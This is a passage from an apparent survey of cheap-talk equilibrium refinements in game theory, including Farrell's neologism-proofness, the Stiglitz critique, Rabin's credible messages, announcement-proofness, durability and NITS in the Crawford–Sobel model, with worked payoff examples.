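The extra assumption about t1 is necessary. If t1 got 6 from a(t2) instead of −1, there would be an equilibrium in which t2 always sends one message, and t1 sends that message half the time and otherwise reveals itself. After the shared message, q is 1/3, and the receiver chooses a(t2) with probability 1/3 and a(T) with probability 2/3. Type t1 gets 2 from either message. Type t2 gets 4/3 and would get only 1 by posing as t1. No neologism is credible against this equilibrium, because "my type is t1" gives t1 nothing extra, "my type is t2" attracts only t1, and "I won't tell you" attracts only t2.

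The effect of t2's temptation shows up clearly if only its payoff from a(t1) varies, with every other number as in Farrell's game.

| t2's payoff from a(t1) | Is the claim credible against babbling? | Is full revelation an equilibrium? | What is neologism-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Yes | Yes | Full revelation |
| Above 0 and at most 2 | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Above 2 | No | No | Babbling |

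For every value above 0, babbling is the only equilibrium outcome, by the same proof as before. But the criterion's result changes at 2. It rejects babbling when t2 has only a moderate incentive to pass for t1 and accepts it when the incentive is strong, even though t1 cannot prove its identity in either case.

In a useful variant of the game, t2 gets −1 from posing as t1, which is now its worst outcome. The claim to be t1 is still credible against babbling, and it now remains credible when the receiver draws conclusions from silence. Type t2 gets 0 once she knows its type and would get −1 by lying, so it does not imitate t1. Full revelation is an equilibrium and is neologism-proof. Type t2 would like to answer "I won't tell you", which would raise its payoff from 0 to 2 if the receiver believed it. But t1 would never say this, because its payoff would fall from 2 to 0, so the receiver has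 no reason to take it at face value. The claim to be t1 defeats both babbling and a third equilibrium, in which t2 imitates t1 half the time.

Peeters and Potters dispute this result. According to them, Rabin's theory predicts revelation in a game with the same rankings, even though t2 would prefer to prevent it. They predict that the types will pool. In their theory, the receiver first settles which messages she will accept and answers all others with a(T). If she accepted "my type is t1", t2 would send an unaccepted message to get a(T). But only t2 would then be sending it, so a(T) would not be the receiver's best reply and the arrangement would collapse. Their conclusion depends on a receiver who still treats unaccepted messages as uninformative when t1 is sending the accepted one. She has enough information to infer that the unaccepted messages come from t2, and in the revealing equilibrium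 she does so.

### Stiglitz's objection

The objection to fixing the payoffs of the types that stay behind originated outside the cheap-talk literature. Cho and Kreps reported it in their 1987 article on the intuitive criterion, credited it to Joseph Stiglitz, and admitted in the same passage that "the Intuitive Criterion is not completely intuitive."

Zeng works through the objection in a two-type version of Michael Spence's model of education. A worker's productivity is 1 or 2, and the firm pays a wage equal to the productivity it expects. Education does not raise productivity, and m units cost a low-productivity worker m and a high-productivity worker m/2. Suppose one worker in ten has low productivity. In one equilibrium, nobody gets an education and everyone earns 1.9.

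The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium. If a worker unexpectedly acquires 0.15 units of education, the firm should conclude that the worker has high productivity and pay 2, because a low-productivity worker could get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 by doing so, which is less than 1.9. A high-productivity worker would then get 2 − 0.075 = 1.925 and gain by deviating.

But if high-productivity workers do this, anyone without education must have low productivity and will earn only 1. A low-productivity worker now compares 1.85 with 1, not with 1.9, and gets the education too. Since both types are then educated, the firm pays educated workers only 1.9. A high-productivity worker ends up with 1.825, less than at the start, so the deviation was not worth making. The figures 1.85, 1.9 and 1 correspond to 1, 2 and 0 for t2 in "I can't tell you".

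When signals are costly, the intuitive criterion still selects an equilibrium. High-productivity workers acquire one unit of education and get 1.5, and low-productivity workers acquire none and get 1. The criterion selects this outcome however rare low-productivity workers become, even though both types would then be better off if nobody studied. Grossman and Perry's test rejects this equilibrium too. If the firm attributes a small amount of education, say 0.05, to both types, it pays 1.9, so low-productivity workers get 1.85, high-productivity workers get 1.875, and both gain. In Zeng's comparison of refinements, no equilibrium of the education model passes Grossman and Perry's test. A refinement can therefore reject every equilibrium even without cheap talk or Farrell's assumptions about language.

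Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT, takes the critique to mean that if players can make speeches to explain their deviations, the model should include both the speeches and what listeners infer from them. Farrell includes the speeches, since they are ordinary moves in a cheap-talk game, but his test leaves out what listeners infer when a player doesn't make the speech. Clark and Fudenberg, in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, describe the critique as a chain of arguments about how one player thinks another should interpret a hypothetical deviation. Such a chain has no obvious place to stop. Farrell stops after the first step, and it takes at least two more to get from "I can't tell you" back to babbling.

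Zeng traces the cheap-talk form of the objection to Rabin's 1990 article and calls Farrell's criterion too demanding. He writes that it captures t1's incentive to reveal itself but "ignores the incentive" of t2 to mimic t1 in an equilibrium. The objection is limited to mimicry in an equilibrium, because Farrell does check t2's incentive outside one. Zeng holds that a message has a definite meaning only as part of an equilibrium, so a deviation should count against the tested equilibrium only if it leads to another equilibrium. *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993) had already taken this approach with undefeated equilibrium, and Zeng's own criterion, persuasiveness, continues it.

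Babbling satisfies persuasiveness in "I can't tell you", but only vacuously, as Zeng says, because there is no other equilibrium to compare it with. A criterion that works by comparing equilibria can never reject a game's only equilibrium, so passing it is not evidence that players would settle on that equilibrium.

### What a first speaker can expect

Farrell's comparison can be defended because he asks whether an unexpected statement would upset an equilibrium, and the first sender to make one still faces the old payoffs. The receiver hasn't yet changed how she interprets silence, so t2 still gets 2 by saying nothing. So t1 is right to make the claim and the receiver to believe it.

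The defence covers more than a single conversation if, as in Farrell's evolutionary interpretation, an equilibrium is a habit in a large population. Suppose that a fraction d of senders of type t1 have begun to make the claim, while all senders of type t2 remain silent. The probability that a silent sender is t1 is then

(1 − d)/(2 − d).

This stays above 1/3 until d reaches 1/2. Up to that point, the receiver's best reply to silence is still a(T), t2 still gets 2 from it, and the claim is both true and profitable. Once more than half of the t1 senders make the claim, silence points to t2 strongly enough to change the receiver's best reply. While d is below 1/2, babbling is vulnerable to innovation, and the criterion correctly detects this. But the remaining t1 senders also want to switch, because the claim gives them 2 and silence gives them 0. The innovation therefore spreads until t2 begins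 to lie.

The defence is weaker for a game played once by people who reason as game theory supposes. To accept the claim, the receiver has to work out that t1 would gain from making it and t2 would not. If she can work this out before hearing the claim, she will expect t1 to make it and will conclude that a silent sender is t2. Type t2 can foresee this, so it knows that silence no longer gives it a payoff of 2. For the old payoffs to apply, the receiver must be able to analyse a new statement when she hears it and yet not have anticipated it. This is plausible for people who follow a habit and meet an unfamiliar phrase, but less so for players who know each other's incentives and reason about them before anyone speaks.

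Clark and Fudenberg model trust in new statements more explicitly. Long-lived senders and receivers meet in random pairs, learn from experience and are gradually replaced. Receivers start out trusting, roughly meaning that they believe a claim about the sender's type until they have seen that message used to lie. Senders actually make the speeches that were only hypothetical in earlier refinements, and receivers learn afterwards whether the claims were true. Receivers therefore have a reason to believe a first claim, without the model assuming that the belief will last.

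Unlike Farrell's criterion, their refinement does not reject babbling. It restricts only the replies to costly signals that nobody sends, and it requires only one suitable message for each such signal. A pure cheap-talk game has no costly signals, so every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, including babbling, satisfies the condition. This does not prove that babbling is stable in their learning model, because the condition is necessary for stability but not sufficient.

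### Whether the missing equilibrium is a finding

One can also defend the criterion by accepting its result. Perhaps "I can't tell you" has no neologism-proof equilibrium because no convention would last in such a situation. Type t1 coins a phrase to identify itself, t2 starts using it too, and the phrase no longer tells them apart. Since Farrell assumes that the language always contains another unused message with the same meaning, t1 can then try "I really am t1", and the process begins again. On this reading, the criterion is right to reject the game's only equilibrium because the way people talk will keep changing, and it would be a mistake to demand that every game have a stable equilibrium.

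This is a coherent position, and the existence of a babbling equilibrium does not refute it. Babbling lasts only as long as the receiver treats a plain statement as noise, and Farrell argues that she may not. However, Rabin and Sobel, in *Deviations, Dynamics and Equilibrium Refinements*, distinguish equilibria that resist deviations from equilibria that are likely to persist because play keeps returning to them, which they call recurrent. In the cycle just described, the receiver returns to a(T) every time she stops believing a phrase. A list of neologism-proof equilibria, which is empty here, shows neither this return nor how long each phase lasts. The length of a phase depends on how fast the receiver learns to distrust a phrase and how fast t1 finds a new one.

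The cycle also requires the receiver to learn that "my type is t1" has become uninformative and still take "I really am t1" at face value. Yet under the criterion the two phrases have the same literal meaning, and the credibility of each depends on who would gain if she believed it. A receiver who judges statements this way should apply her experience with the first phrase to the second. After a few rounds she would distrust any claim to be t1, and babbling would then be stable. Non-existence is therefore a fair description of a population that is still learning how informative such claims are, but babbling is the better prediction for one that has already learned, even though the criterion rejects it.

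Another problem with treating every case of non-existence as a discovery about behaviour is that non-existence is not limited to small examples built to produce it. It also occurs with a continuum of types in the standard case of Crawford and Sobel's model, which economists use to study ordinary expert advice. Farrell and Rabin did not go that far in defending the criterion. In 1996 they still thought the approach "broadly correct", but they called the exact way to implement it "more problematic" and pointed readers to modifications by Rabin and others.

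## Stricter and richer tests of what a sender says, 1990–1997

In 1996 Farrell and Rabin judged that Farrell's approach was right but its exact form unsettled. They had two modifications in mind. Rabin's sets stricter conditions for the receiver to believe a statement, while the one by Steven Matthews, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite lets the sender say more at once, which gives her more ways to upset an equilibrium. Later authors asked what happens if the receiver can reply with a question, and whether the receiver's beliefs should depend on the equilibrium being tested.

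### Credibility without an equilibrium

Matthew Rabin's *Communication between rational agents* (1990) assumes that people tend to tell the truth and believe what they hear, but use the incentives of the game to check whether doing so is rational. Rabin assumes that the players are rational and that each knows the other is, but not that they are in equilibrium, which would mean that each also correctly predicts what the other will do. A theory of how talk comes to be understood can hardly start by assuming that the listener already knows how every message will be used. In their later survey, Farrell and Rabin reject the popular idea that cheap talk ensures equilibrium play.

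Rabin's concept is called credible message rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some expectation about what the other player will do, where that expected play is itself a best reply to some expectation, and so on. These expectations need not be correct. Rabin also requires that the receiver believe credible statements and that the sender know this.

Farrell's test compares what a type would get by making a claim with its equilibrium payoff u*(t), so it cannot be applied when no equilibrium is being tested. A type that would do fairly well by making a claim might still send another message in the hope of doing better. Rabin therefore requires, in Peeters and Potters' restatement, that the receiver's reply to a credible statement be the favourite action of every type the statement names. Such a type has no reason to say anything else, whatever it expects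 other messages to achieve. The receiver judges statements together, as a profile of claims about non-overlapping sets of types. Types that no claim names may send any message, as long as nothing they might sensibly do would change her reply to the claims.

One of Rabin's examples has two equally likely types, t1 and t2. Type t1 gets 10 from its favourite action, which the receiver prefers whenever she thinks the probability of t1 is at least 2/7. Type t2 gets 6 from the same action and may well claim to be t1. But even if t2 always lies, the probability of t1 after the claim is 1/2, so the receiver's reply stays the same and she can safely act on the claim. Type t2 would get 8 from another action and might try a different message to get it, but no belief makes that action the receiver's best reply.

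In the simple games, Rabin's test mostly agrees with Farrell's. In the first job game, Sally gets her favourite job by telling the truth, whether her ability is high or low. In "I won't tell you", both types get their favourite action by making the vague statement. In the second job game, a low-ability Sally would also claim high ability, and her lie would change the job Rayco offers, so the claim is not credible.

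The two tests disagree when a statement makes its speakers better off but doesn't get them their favourite outcome. In the three-type game that Baliga and Sjöström use for partial disclosure, "my type is t1 or t2" raises both types' payoffs from 1 to 2 and passes Farrell's test. It fails Rabin's test because t1 would get 4 if the receiver were sure of its type. The more precise claims fail both tests because t3 would mimic them. No statement in the game is credible under Rabin's test, and babbling survives it.

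Another of Rabin's games gives a reason for this strictness, which otherwise looks excessive. The game has four equally likely types, arranged in a circle. The table shows the sender's payoffs, without the tiny amounts that Peeters and Potters add to break ties.

| What the receiver believes | t1 gets | t2 gets | t3 gets | t4 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "t1 or t2" | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
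| "t2 or t3" | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| "t3 or t4" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| "t4 or t1" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The sender's exact type | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the four paired claims is credible in Farrell's sense when compared with babbling, because the two types it names gain and the other two get 0 either way. But the receiver cannot believe all four. If she did, t1 would say "t1 or t2", t2 would say "t2 or t3", and so on around the circle. Each claim would then come from a single type, and once the receiver realised this, every type would get −1. Farrell's test misses this problem because it is applied to one statement at a time. All four claims fail Rabin's test, since each names a type that would prefer to make a different claim, and he considers babbling a very plausible outcome of this game.

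Peeters and Potters disagree with Rabin. The game has an equilibrium in which the sender says either "t1 or t2" or "t3 or t4", and another that uses the other two claims. They think the players should at least try to coordinate on one of these, although t1 and t3 prefer the first and t2 and t4 the second. They also find Rabin's demand for the favourite action too severe, because it makes communication impossible in many games where one would expect some. They argue that if both players can do better than under babbling, that may be reason enough to send a message and believe it. They concede that the receiver cannot check which equilibrium the sender has in mind, which supports Rabin's view when strangers play the game only once.

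### Announcements: who would speak, and what each would say

Farrell's neologism only names a set of types. In *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (1990, published as an article in 1991), Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite allow a longer speech, which they call an announcement. The sender states which types would deviate from the tested equilibrium and what each of them would say, and then sends one of those messages. For example, a sender might say, "My type is t1 or t2. If it were t1 I would tell you, and if it were t2 I would tell you that. It is t1."

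To state the conditions, let K be the set of types that would deviate, and let K(t) be the group of types in K that would send the same message as t. A receiver who believes the announcement answers that message with a(K(t)). In the version that Baliga and Sjöström set out, the announcement is credible if

- every type in K gains: u(t, a(K(t))) > u*(t) for every t in K;
- no other type is tempted: u(t, a(K(s))) ≤ u*(t) for every t outside K and every s in K;
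- no deviating type wants another's message: u(t, a(K(t))) ≥ u(t, a(K(s))) for all t and s in K.

An equilibrium is strongly announcement-proof if no announcement meets these three conditions. A neologism is an announcement in which all the types in K send the same message. The condition about swapping messages then holds automatically, and the other two become Farrell's conditions. Every strongly announcement-proof equilibrium is therefore neologism-proof.

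The converse is false. In the earlier two-type game, each type gets 2 if the receiver identifies it correctly, 1 if she takes it for the other type and 0 if she learns nothing. Babbling is neologism-proof there because each type would mimic the other's claim. But suppose the sender announces that both types would identify themselves. Each type then gets 2 instead of 0, no type is left outside K, and a type that used the other's message would get only 1, so the announcement is credible and babbling fails. This test compares what a type would get by lying with what it would get by telling the truth under the same plan, a comparison that Farrell's test leaves out in this game.

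Plain announcement-proofness adds a condition on the announcement, so it rejects fewer equilibria. Suppose that some other announcement, with deviating types K′ and groups K′(t), also meets the three conditions. Then every type that belongs to both K and K′ must do at least as well under the original one:

u(t, a(K(t))) ≥ u(t, a(K′(t))).

In the four-type circle, the announcement "t1 or t2" meets the three basic conditions against babbling, so babbling is not strongly announcement-proof. But "t2 or t3" also meets them and gives t2 a payoff of 10 instead of 5, so "t1 or t2" fails the extra condition. The other pairs fail it too, as do the two plans in which all four types speak, because some type always gets 5 where a rival plan would give it 10. Babbling is therefore announcement-proof in the plain sense. The extra condition deals with competing speeches much as Rabin's does, but it requires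 only that a type have no better credible speech, not that it get its favourite action.

Matthews and colleagues also proposed weak announcement-proofness and presented the three criteria as nested, with the weak one intended to reject the fewest equilibria. Conlon (1997), in *Coordination and weak announcement proofness*, showed that the nesting does not always hold, since an equilibrium can pass the plain test and fail the weak one. Conlon also proved that, in the simple sender–receiver games that Matthews and colleagues consider, the weak criterion usually selects the equilibrium that Pareto-dominates all the others, if there is one, meaning that nobody does worse in it and somebody does better. The criterion is therefore useful for games where the players' difficulty is coordination, but less so for games such as "I won't tell you", where the sender and the receiver prefer different equilibria.

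### A receiver who can ask again

All these tests assume that the receiver acts after a single message. Baliga and Sjöström questioned this assumption with their three-type game, and they require both an equilibrium and any objection to it to survive further questions from the receiver.

Their definition of durability starts with single types and builds up to larger sets. A credible neologism that names one type is always durable, because it cannot be narrowed further. A credible neologism that names a larger set S is durable if, once the receiver has ruled out every type outside S, no smaller claim would be both credible and durable against her reply to S. An equilibrium is durable neologism-proof only if no credible and durable neologism exists against it. In addition, after the receiver has heard any one of its messages and ruled out the types that do not send it, no credible and durable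 neologism may exist among the types that do.

Questions left the receiver worse off in the three-type game, but they can also help her. Baliga and Sjöström show this in a game with four equally likely types, one action to match each type, and two other actions, E and F. Each cell below lists the sender's payoff first, and an action that matches the wrong type gives both players 0. In the original, the receiver gets 5 for a correct match, but she would then rather guess one type than choose E or F. Lowering that payoff to 2.5 makes the example work.

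| | Matching action | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type t1 | 2, 2.5 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Type t2 | 2, 2.5 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Type t3 | 2, 2.5 | 3, 1 | 0, −8 |
| Type t4 | 2, 2.5 | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |

Under full revelation every type gets 2. The statement "my type is t1, t2 or t3" would lead the receiver to choose E, which gives those three types 3 and t4 nothing. Only the three named types gain from the statement, so it is credible, and full revelation is not neologism-proof. The equilibrium in which t1, t2 and t3 share a message and t4 reveals itself passes Farrell's test. Types t1 and t2 would like to say "t1 or t2" and get F, but the statement is not credible because t4 would say it too, for a payoff of 8.

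Suppose the receiver can ask again after the shared message. She has ruled out t4, so the claim "t1 or t2" is now credible. It raises the payoffs of those two types from 3 to 4, while t3's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it made the same claim. She cannot then separate t1 from t2, because each would drop to 2 by revealing its type. The shared message is not durable, so the equilibrium that relies on it fails. The objection to full revelation was a message from the same three types, so it is not durable either, and full revelation passes the test. The receiver's expected payoff rises from 1.375 to 2.5.

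Baliga and Sjöström recognise an obvious reply to this argument as a version of the Stiglitz critique. If t4 foresees the second question, it will also send the shared message and then claim to be "t1 or t2". The receiver could no longer rule t4 out, so her question would fail, and the original equilibrium may be reasonable after all. Baliga and Sjöström answer that their argument is a proof by contradiction. If the shared message really convinced the receiver that the type was t1, t2 or t3, she could extract more. That possibility would attract t4, so the message cannot convince her, and the equilibrium that assumes it does must be wrong. They add that only someone who rejects Farrell's reasoning altogether could dispute the first step. But "I can't tell you" calls that very reasoning into question, so the defence will persuade only readers who already accept Farrell's test for a single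 message.

Baliga and Sjöström have their own reservation about durable neologisms. In another of their examples, babbling gives each of three equally likely types a payoff of 1. The statement "my type is t1 or t2" would raise t1's payoff to 2 and t2's to 3, and lower t3's to −1, so it is credible. It is not durable, because t1 would then identify itself and get 3, and t2 would not want to imitate it. The definition therefore discards the statement and does not rule out babbling, even though t1 and t2 would both end up with 3 after t1's further statement, and the receiver would learn which of them she faces.

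Baliga and Sjöström therefore consider objections that unfold over several days, in which the sender first says "t1 or t2" and the next day says which. The receiver has to foresee the second statement and wait for it. With an announcement, the sender can avoid the wait by putting the whole conversation into one speech. They find that an equilibrium survives every credible sequence of neologisms exactly when it is durable announcement-proof, meaning that it survives every announcement that further questions could not break up.

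They build this criterion on the strong version of announcement-proofness because durability is defined step by step. Durability for a set of a given size depends on durability for smaller sets. The plain version has an extra condition that compares an announcement with its rivals, which may involve larger sets, so the step-by-step definition would no longer work.

### The claim to be t1 under each test

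In "I can't tell you", the receiver's actions a(t1), a(t2) and a(T) give t1 payoffs of 2, −1 and 0, and give t2 payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. Babbling is the only equilibrium outcome, but Farrell's test rejects it because the test compares t2's payoff of 1 from lying with the 2 that t2 gets from silence under babbling, not with the 0 that t2 would get from silence once t1 identifies itself. The table shows which payoff each test uses to decide whether an outsider (a type that the claim does not name) would lie.

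| Test | Payoff against which the test measures an outsider's lie | Babbling in "I can't tell you" | Does some equilibrium always pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell's neologism-proofness | Old | Rejected | No |
| Rabin's credible messages, equilibrium version | The worst the outsider could otherwise expect | Survives | Yes |
| Strong announcement-proofness | Old | Rejected | No |
| Plain announcement-proofness | Old | Rejected | No |
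| Durable neologism-proofness | Old | Rejected | No |
| Durable announcement-proofness | Old | Rejected | No |

To apply the announcement tests, let K contain only t1. Type t1 gets 2 instead of 0, while type t2 would get 1, less than its old payoff of 2. Since t1 is the only type making an announcement, there is no other announced message it could prefer. The strong version therefore rejects babbling. The plain version does too, because 2 is the most t1 can ever get, so no rival announcement could give it more. This doesn't settle whether the weak version rejects babbling, because its result may differ from the plain version's in either direction.

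Requiring durability doesn't change the result either. The claim names a single type, so further questions can't divide it, and both durable criteria reject babbling. The game has no other equilibrium outcome, so no equilibrium passes any of these tests, just as none passes Farrell's. Longer speeches and further questions help when a type can't find the right words or when the receiver stops listening too soon, but neither is the problem here.

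Rabin's definition gives the opposite result. The claim to be t1 brings t1 its favourite action. But t2 may expect any action that a rational receiver might take after another message, including a(t2), which is worth 0 to t2. If t2 expects a(t2), it does better by claiming to be t1, which would bring it 1. If t2 always lies, the receiver's belief after the claim returns to 1/2 and she switches to a(T), so the claim is not credible. The statement "my type is t2" would bring t2 0 rather than its favourite payoff of 2, and "I won't tell you" would bring t1 0 rather than 2, so no statement is credible and none upsets babbling.

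The comparison also explains why Rabin predicts revelation in the variant where t2 gets −1 from passing for t1. That is t2's lowest possible payoff, so no expectation would give t2 a reason to lie, and the receiver can safely believe t1.

Rationality alone does not force the players to babble in "I can't tell you". Type t1 might claim to be t1 and the receiver might believe it, while t2 stays silent because he mistakenly expects her to still choose a(T). Each of them would be acting sensibly given some expectation. Predicting a(T) for both types requires an equilibrium assumption, and Peeters and Potters remark that Rabin reintroduces one at this point in a restricted form. Unlike Farrell's neologism-proof equilibrium, Rabin's equilibrium version, credible message equilibrium, is guaranteed to exist, and *Communication between rational agents* proves this for simple communication games. However,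 in a game with no credible statements, the test rules out no equilibrium.

*Credible proposals in communication games* (Zapater 1997) avoids relying on the old payoffs more directly. Zapater's theory, like Rabin's, does not assume equilibrium, and he uses it to choose among equilibria. The receiver's beliefs after an unexpected message do not depend on the payoffs in the tested equilibrium, and he argues that this makes the approach immune to the Stiglitz critique. In "I can't tell you", Farrell's only reason for trusting the claim is that t2 already gets 2 and so would not make it. Zapater's receiver cannot use that reason, and there is no obvious substitute. If she believed the claim whatever the tested equilibrium, t2 would lie, because it would get 1 by lying and 0 by being identified. On this reasoning, babbling should survive.

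Rabin's test and announcement-proofness also give different results when types lie along a line, as in Crawford and Sobel's leading example. Chen and colleagues note that if that example has several equilibria, announcement-proofness eliminates all of them and Rabin's test eliminates none.

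## The Crawford–Sobel model, where no informative equilibrium survives, 1993–2024

Crawford and Sobel put the sender's types on a line, so a sender can exaggerate slightly by imitating a nearby type. Most applied work uses their leading example, in which types are uniformly distributed and payoffs are quadratic. Farrell's criterion rejects every informative equilibrium of this example. Over a range of parameters, it also rejects babbling, even where babbling is the only equilibrium outcome.

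### Three equilibria at a bias of 1/20

The type t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number a and gets −(a − t)², while the sender gets −(a − t − b)², where the bias b is positive and known to both. The receiver therefore wants the action t, and the sender wants t + b. For example, a department asking a ministry for money has such preferences if it always wants a little more than it needs.

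Full revelation is not an equilibrium, because a sender whom the receiver believed would add b to the truth. In every equilibrium the line instead divides into intervals. All types in an interval send the same message, and the receiver answers with the interval's midpoint. A type on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two replies, so its favourite action lies halfway between them. If the boundaries are t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on, this means

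tᵢ + b = ½ · [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2],

which rearranges to

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so messages indicating higher intervals are vaguer. Since the intervals must fit into a line of length 1, an equilibrium with N of them exists only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. An equilibrium with two intervals therefore requires a bias b below 1/4. At b = 1/20, an equilibrium can have one, two or three intervals.

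| Intervals | Receiver's actions | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 0 to 0.4, 0.4 to 1 | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.023 |
| 0 to 2/15, 2/15 to 7/15, 7/15 to 1 | 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15 | 0.016 |

The sender's expected loss is b² = 0.0025 higher than the receiver's in each row, so before the sender learns her type, both players rank the equilibria in the same order. Applied papers usually assume the equilibrium with the most actions for this reason. Chen and colleagues do not find the argument compelling, because a sender who already knows her type may disagree. Type 0.45 wants the action 0.5 and gets it under babbling, but gets only 0.3 in the three-action equilibrium. They also point out that calling the three-action equilibrium "most informative" is misleading, because it pools types 0.39 and 0.41, which the two-action equilibrium separates.

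### What the highest types can say

Farrell's criterion gives no better reason for choosing among the three equilibria, because the highest types can break each of them with a credible neologism. The top interval is so long that its midpoint, the action the receiver takes, is too far from what the types near its upper end want.

Suppose the top interval starts at s, so the receiver answers its message with (1 + s)/2. If she believed the neologism "my type is above x", she would choose (1 + x)/2. The claim is credible if type x is indifferent between the two replies:

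x + b = ½ · [(1 + s)/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = (2 + s − 4b)/3.

Types above x want a higher action than type x does, so they strictly gain from the claim. Types between s and x prefer the old reply. Types below s already prefer their own replies to the one for the top interval, and the new reply is higher still, so they don't gain either. The claim is therefore true of exactly the types that gain from it.

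| Equilibrium actions at b = 1/20 | s | Credible claim | Old reply to these types | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | "above 0.6" | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.4 | "above 11/15" | 0.7 | 0.867 |
| 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15 | 7/15 | "above 34/45" | 0.733 | 0.878 |

None of the three equilibria at b = 1/20 is neologism-proof. The formula gives an x between s and 1 whenever the top interval is longer than 2b. In any equilibrium with two or more intervals, the top one is longer than 4b, so every informative equilibrium fails, whatever the bias.

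The other tests from the early 1990s do not help, since announcement-proofness also rejects these equilibria and Rabin's test rejects none of them. Rabin's test requires that speakers get their favourite action, which is too strict here. Different types generally have different favourites, and a type t that identifies itself exactly gets the action t when it wants t + b. The only exceptions are the types from 1 − b upwards, which all want 1, the highest action the receiver would ever choose. But the receiver would choose 1 only if the claim named type 1 alone, and the types just below would then make that claim too.

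### Babbling alone, and still rejected

Chen and colleagues state that no outcome in this example is neologism-proof when there are several equilibrium outcomes, which means a bias below 1/4. Iwata, in *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibility*, credits Farrell with the same result but without this condition. Gordon and colleagues write that "typically" no equilibrium is neologism-proof. The formula for x, calculated from the definitions, reconciles these statements and extends the failure to cases where babbling is the only equilibrium outcome.

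Under babbling s is 0, so x = (2 − 4b)/3, which is positive for every bias below 1/2. Two-interval equilibria disappear at 1/4, so from 1/4 up to 1/2 babbling is the only equilibrium outcome, and the highest types can still break it with a credible neologism.

When b = 0.3, the claim "my type is above 4/15" (about 0.27) would change the receiver's reply from 0.5 to 0.633. Type 4/15 wants 0.567, halfway between the two. A type just below, such as 0.26, wants 0.56 and prefers 0.5, so under Farrell's criterion it would stay silent. But if the types above 4/15 make the claim, the receiver infers from silence that the type is between 0 and 4/15 and replies with 0.133. Type 0.26 must then choose between 0.633 and 0.133, so it makes the claim, as does every other type above 1/12.

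Once the receiver notices this, she lowers her reply to the claim to 0.542 and her reply to silence to 0.042. Even type 0, which wants 0.3, now prefers 0.542 because it is closer than 0.042. Every type therefore makes the claim, so it conveys no information and the receiver returns to 0.5. The types just below the cutoff have the same role as t2 in "I can't tell you".

When the bias is 1/2 or more, the babbling equilibrium is neologism-proof. No type wants an action below 0.5, so no type would claim to be low. If a claim would raise the action, every type above some cutoff would make it. For the claim to be true, that cutoff would have to be x, which is zero or negative at these biases.

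| Bias | Equilibrium outcomes | Neologism-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 1/4 | Babbling and at least one informative outcome | None |
| From 1/4 up to, but not including, 1/2 | Babbling | None |
| 1/2 or more | Babbling | Babbling |

Chen and colleagues' condition is thus sufficient for the failure but not necessary, while the unconditional version is too broad. As in the two-type game, babbling fails the criterion when the temptation to exaggerate is moderate but passes when it is strong.

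With a smaller bias, a deviation from babbling can lead to an informative equilibrium. When b = 1/20, types above 0.6 deviate by claiming to be above 0.6, and the receiver then responds to silence with 0.3. Types between 0.5 and 0.6 now prefer to make the claim too. If the receiver and the sender keep adjusting to each other, the cutoff falls to 0.45, then 0.425, and approaches 0.4, the boundary in the two-action equilibrium. The claim loses its literal meaning, but it has moved the players to a better equilibrium. In general, one round of adjustment changes a cutoff x to x/2 + 1/4 − b. The cutoff settles at 1/2 − 2b if the bias is below 1/4, and falls to 0 otherwise. Farrell's criterion rejects babbling in both cases, but the claim leads away from babbling only when the bias is below 1/4.

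### No incentive to separate

*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, the 2008 paper by Chen and colleagues, looks at the other end of the line. An equilibrium satisfies their condition, called no incentive to separate or NITS, if the lowest type does at least as well in it as it would if the receiver knew its type:

u(0, equilibrium action) ≥ u(0, a(0)).

In the uniform-quadratic example, type 0 wants the action b, but if it revealed itself, the receiver would choose a(0) = 0, which is a distance b away. Type 0 therefore has no incentive to reveal itself if its equilibrium action is at most 2b, or 0.1 when b = 1/20.

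| Equilibrium actions | Action for type 0 | Distance from its favourite, 0.05 | Does it satisfy NITS? | Credible claim by low types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No | "below 4/15" |
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.15 | No | "below 1/15" |
| 1/15, 3/10 and 11/15 | 1/15 | 0.017 | Yes | None |

Only the three-action equilibrium passes. In the other two, the lowest type shares a message with so many higher types that the receiver's action is higher than the lowest type wants, even with its upward bias.

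The same thing happens at every bias. In an equilibrium with N intervals, the lowest interval has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), and NITS fails when this exceeds 4b. This is equivalent to 2bN(N + 1) < 1, the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals to exist. NITS therefore rules out an equilibrium exactly when another interval would fit at the bottom, so only the equilibrium with the most actions survives. When babbling is the only equilibrium outcome, it satisfies NITS.

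Chen and colleagues prove much of this for other distributions and payoffs in the Crawford–Sobel class. An equilibrium with the maximum number of actions always satisfies NITS, so NITS never rules out every equilibrium. To prove that no other equilibrium satisfies it, they need a regularity condition from Crawford and Sobel's article. The condition requires that, if two sequences of boundaries both start at 0 and satisfy the indifference condition, the one with the longer first interval also has the higher value at every later boundary. The uniform-quadratic example satisfies this regularity condition.

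The last column of the table shows how NITS relates to Farrell's criterion. If the lowest interval has length t₁, the claim "my type is below y" is credible for y = (t₁ − 4b)/3, which is positive exactly when NITS fails. Chen and colleagues prove in general that an equilibrium that fails NITS is never neologism-proof. Their condition keeps Farrell's objection when it comes from types at the bottom of the type space but drops the objection from types at the top, which had eliminated the last equilibrium.

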